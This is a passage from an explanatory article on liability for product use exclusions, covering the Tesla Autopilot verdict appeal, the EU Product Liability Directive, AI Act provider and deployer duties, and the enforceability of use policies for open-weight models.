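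In February 2025, a Florida appeals court had refused to allow punitive damages in *Tesla v. Banner*, a case about the 2019 crash in Delray Beach. It did so partly because Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers against misuse and had met industry standards. Judge Bloom considered her case different because the plaintiffs had evidence of what Tesla knew, what other carmakers had done and what Tesla could have changed.

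#### The appeal

In its motion against the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the injuries and that the company had no duty to warn him. In February 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal (2026)). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending.

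The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment against Tesla or at least reduce the punitive damages (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the company did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment.

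The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, makes the fullest argument in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with three other groups. The brief argues that road restrictions, camera-based driver monitoring and braking for hazards outside the lane were not standard in 2019, and that juries tend to judge old designs with hindsight. It also warns that more sensitive braking can make a car stop when there is no hazard and get hit from behind.

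The concern about braking is a good reason not to require that feature. It is a much weaker reason not to require a road restriction, which General Motors already used and which wouldn't make a car brake suddenly. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also argues that Tesla might have faced less liability if it had offered no driver assistance at all, so the verdict could discourage companies from developing features that save lives. But a company could instead keep driver assistance and block it on roads it wasn't designed for.

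The appeal could change the amount considerably. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensation, but the parties disagree about whether to count the full $129 million or only Tesla's share. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits punitive damages to the amount of its share.

| Possible result | What Tesla would owe, before interest |
|---|---|
| The court upholds the whole award | $243 million |
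| It caps punitive damages at three times Tesla's share | $170 million |
| It limits them to the same amount as Tesla's share | $85 million |
| It removes them | $43 million |
| It rules that Tesla isn't liable | Nothing |

### The EU's new liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, expressly covers software. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still governs products sold earlier, so both will be in use for years.

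Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the instructions, the reasonably foreseeable use and the needs of the product's intended users. A stated exclusion is therefore relevant, but doesn't by itself determine whether the product is defective.

Under the directive's recitals, which explain its articles, a warning cannot by itself make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Foreseeable use includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator's lapse in concentration. A European court could apply this to a driver whose attention wanders while the car is steering, but might still decide that searching the floor for a phone at 62 mph was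 unreasonable.

Exclusions help a manufacturer most when they describe what a product does. If an eye-screening device's label states clearly that it doesn't detect glaucoma, patients aren't entitled to expect that it will. An exclusion helps less when the product keeps working in a situation its maker has called dangerous, especially if the maker could have cheaply prevented that.

Article 13 also differs from Florida law on shared fault. If a defect and another person's actions together cause an injury, the manufacturer owes the victim full compensation, though national law may let it recover part of it from the other person. The victim's own carelessness can reduce the amount. On the Florida jury's figures, Tesla would have owed the full $129 million in compensation instead of $42.6 million, but the directive does not provide for punitive damages.

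A manufacturer also cannot use a contract to limit its liability to an injured person under the directive. If a hospital agrees to accept all risk from an excluded use, it might have to pay in the end, but the patient could still claim against the manufacturer.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act mainly sets duties that regulators enforce with fines. Under the Act, a developer that puts an AI system on the market is a "provider". The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or decide how urgently emergency patients need care.

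These duties have not started yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws. Cars mostly follow separate vehicle-approval rules.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system's instructions to state its intended purpose, its accuracy and the known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. They must also cover circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Where appropriate, they must describe how well the system works for particular groups. A provider that knew its hiring tool was less accurate on applications in Basque would therefore have to disclose this.

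Article 9 requires more than disclosure. Providers must remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control those that remain, and give deployers the information they need. If the tool could easily detect Basque and send those applications to a person, a sentence in the instructions would be a poor substitute for doing so.

Under Article 26, the deployer must take appropriate measures to follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent people and monitor the system. An employer that ignored a clearly stated language limit would breach its own duty. The provider's duties would remain, because it had to plan for foreseeable misuse.

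#### When a deployer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, if a company changes the purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk, that company becomes the provider. For example, an employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants could have to take on the risk management, testing and documentation itself.

The original provider normally has to help by sharing information and giving reasonable technical access. But it doesn't have to hand over documentation if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Such an exclusion moves work to the deployer, because an employer that ignored it would have to document the system without the developer's help and without being able to examine its training.

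Lawmakers probably meant the exception to remove only the original provider's duty to help, since the only duty it mentions is handing over documentation. But its wording cancels the whole paragraph, including the rule that the original provider stops being the provider. On a literal reading, a developer that forbade high-risk use might therefore remain a provider alongside the employer.

A developer can't easily forbid use in hiring in its terms while selling the chatbot to recruiters, because sales material also counts in determining a system's intended purpose under the Act. Separately, Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on those models information about their capabilities and limits. Chae and colleagues explain that models under a free and open-source licence are generally exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

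### Use policies for downloadable models

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can require customers to agree to an acceptable use policy. Chae and colleagues give several reasons why such a policy may not bind people who download a model instead.

Users may never have agreed to a written exclusion. American courts are generally reluctant to enforce linked terms if the user had no real notice of them. In 2014, for example, a federal appeals court refused to hold a Barnes & Noble customer to terms linked at the bottom of the bookseller's web pages. A use policy is even harder to enforce if the model card doesn't mention it.

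The licence may also contradict the policy. Apache 2.0, the most common licence in the researchers' sample of 500 popular models, gives everyone broad permission to use, change and share the work. A developer that releases a model under this licence but forbids certain uses on another web page has tried to take back part of the permission it granted. In the sample, 61.4% of models had permissive licences of this kind.

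The main counter-argument rests on custom licences. Meta's Llama licence, for example, includes the use policy in its terms. Another 17.8% of the sample had custom licences with use restrictions. A website can also require people to accept the terms before downloading, which makes it hard for them to argue later that they didn't know the terms.

But custom licences have weaknesses too. Copyright generally requires a human author, so it may not protect a model's weights. If it doesn't, someone who got a copy from a third party and never accepted the terms could argue that they didn't need a licence. The developer also has to find out about a violation, which may happen inside a company's private systems or in another country.

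Chae and colleagues accept that lawsuits alone won't solve this. They propose revising Apache 2.0 to include a use policy, requiring users to acknowledge safety information before downloading, and letting hosting sites remove models that people repeatedly misuse. These measures would probably work best on established companies, whose lawyers read licences and whose customers can sue them. They would do little to stop an anonymous user who already has a copy.

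Even a binding licence restricts only the uses it mentions. If a model card lists Quechua as out of scope but the licence doesn't refer to the card, a clinic that uses the model in Quechua probably hasn't broken any contract.

### What the rules encourage developers to do

Use policies and the exception in Article 25 give developers a reason to write broad exclusions. A developer can write "not for high-risk use" with little effort and may then avoid having to help anyone who ignores it. The developer also loses little by excluding tasks the model does well. But a hospital can't learn from such an exclusion which tasks the model does badly.

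Articles 13 and 26 favor precise limits, because a regulator can hardly blame an employer for breaking a limit the employer couldn't understand. "Only for applications in French and German" is easy to follow and to check. In American litigation, however, precision can hurt the company, since a precise limit may later serve as evidence that it knew about a danger. Its lawyers might therefore prefer vague wording, although a vague warning is harder to defend in a failure-to-warn case.

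Design defect law and the EU directive give manufacturers a financial reason to enforce their limits, but its strength depends on how much of the compensation they expect to pay. Suppose an unenforced limit will lead to $3 million in compensation, and blocking the excluded use would cost $2 million. A manufacturer that expects to pay 33% of the compensation, as Tesla did, would owe about $1 million and save money by not building the block. One that owes the full $3 million would build it, unless it expected to recover enough from careless users. Punitive damages in the same proportion to compensation as in the Benavides verdict would raise the first manufacturer's bill to more than $5 million, so the appeal in that case could affect whether other companies enforce their limits.
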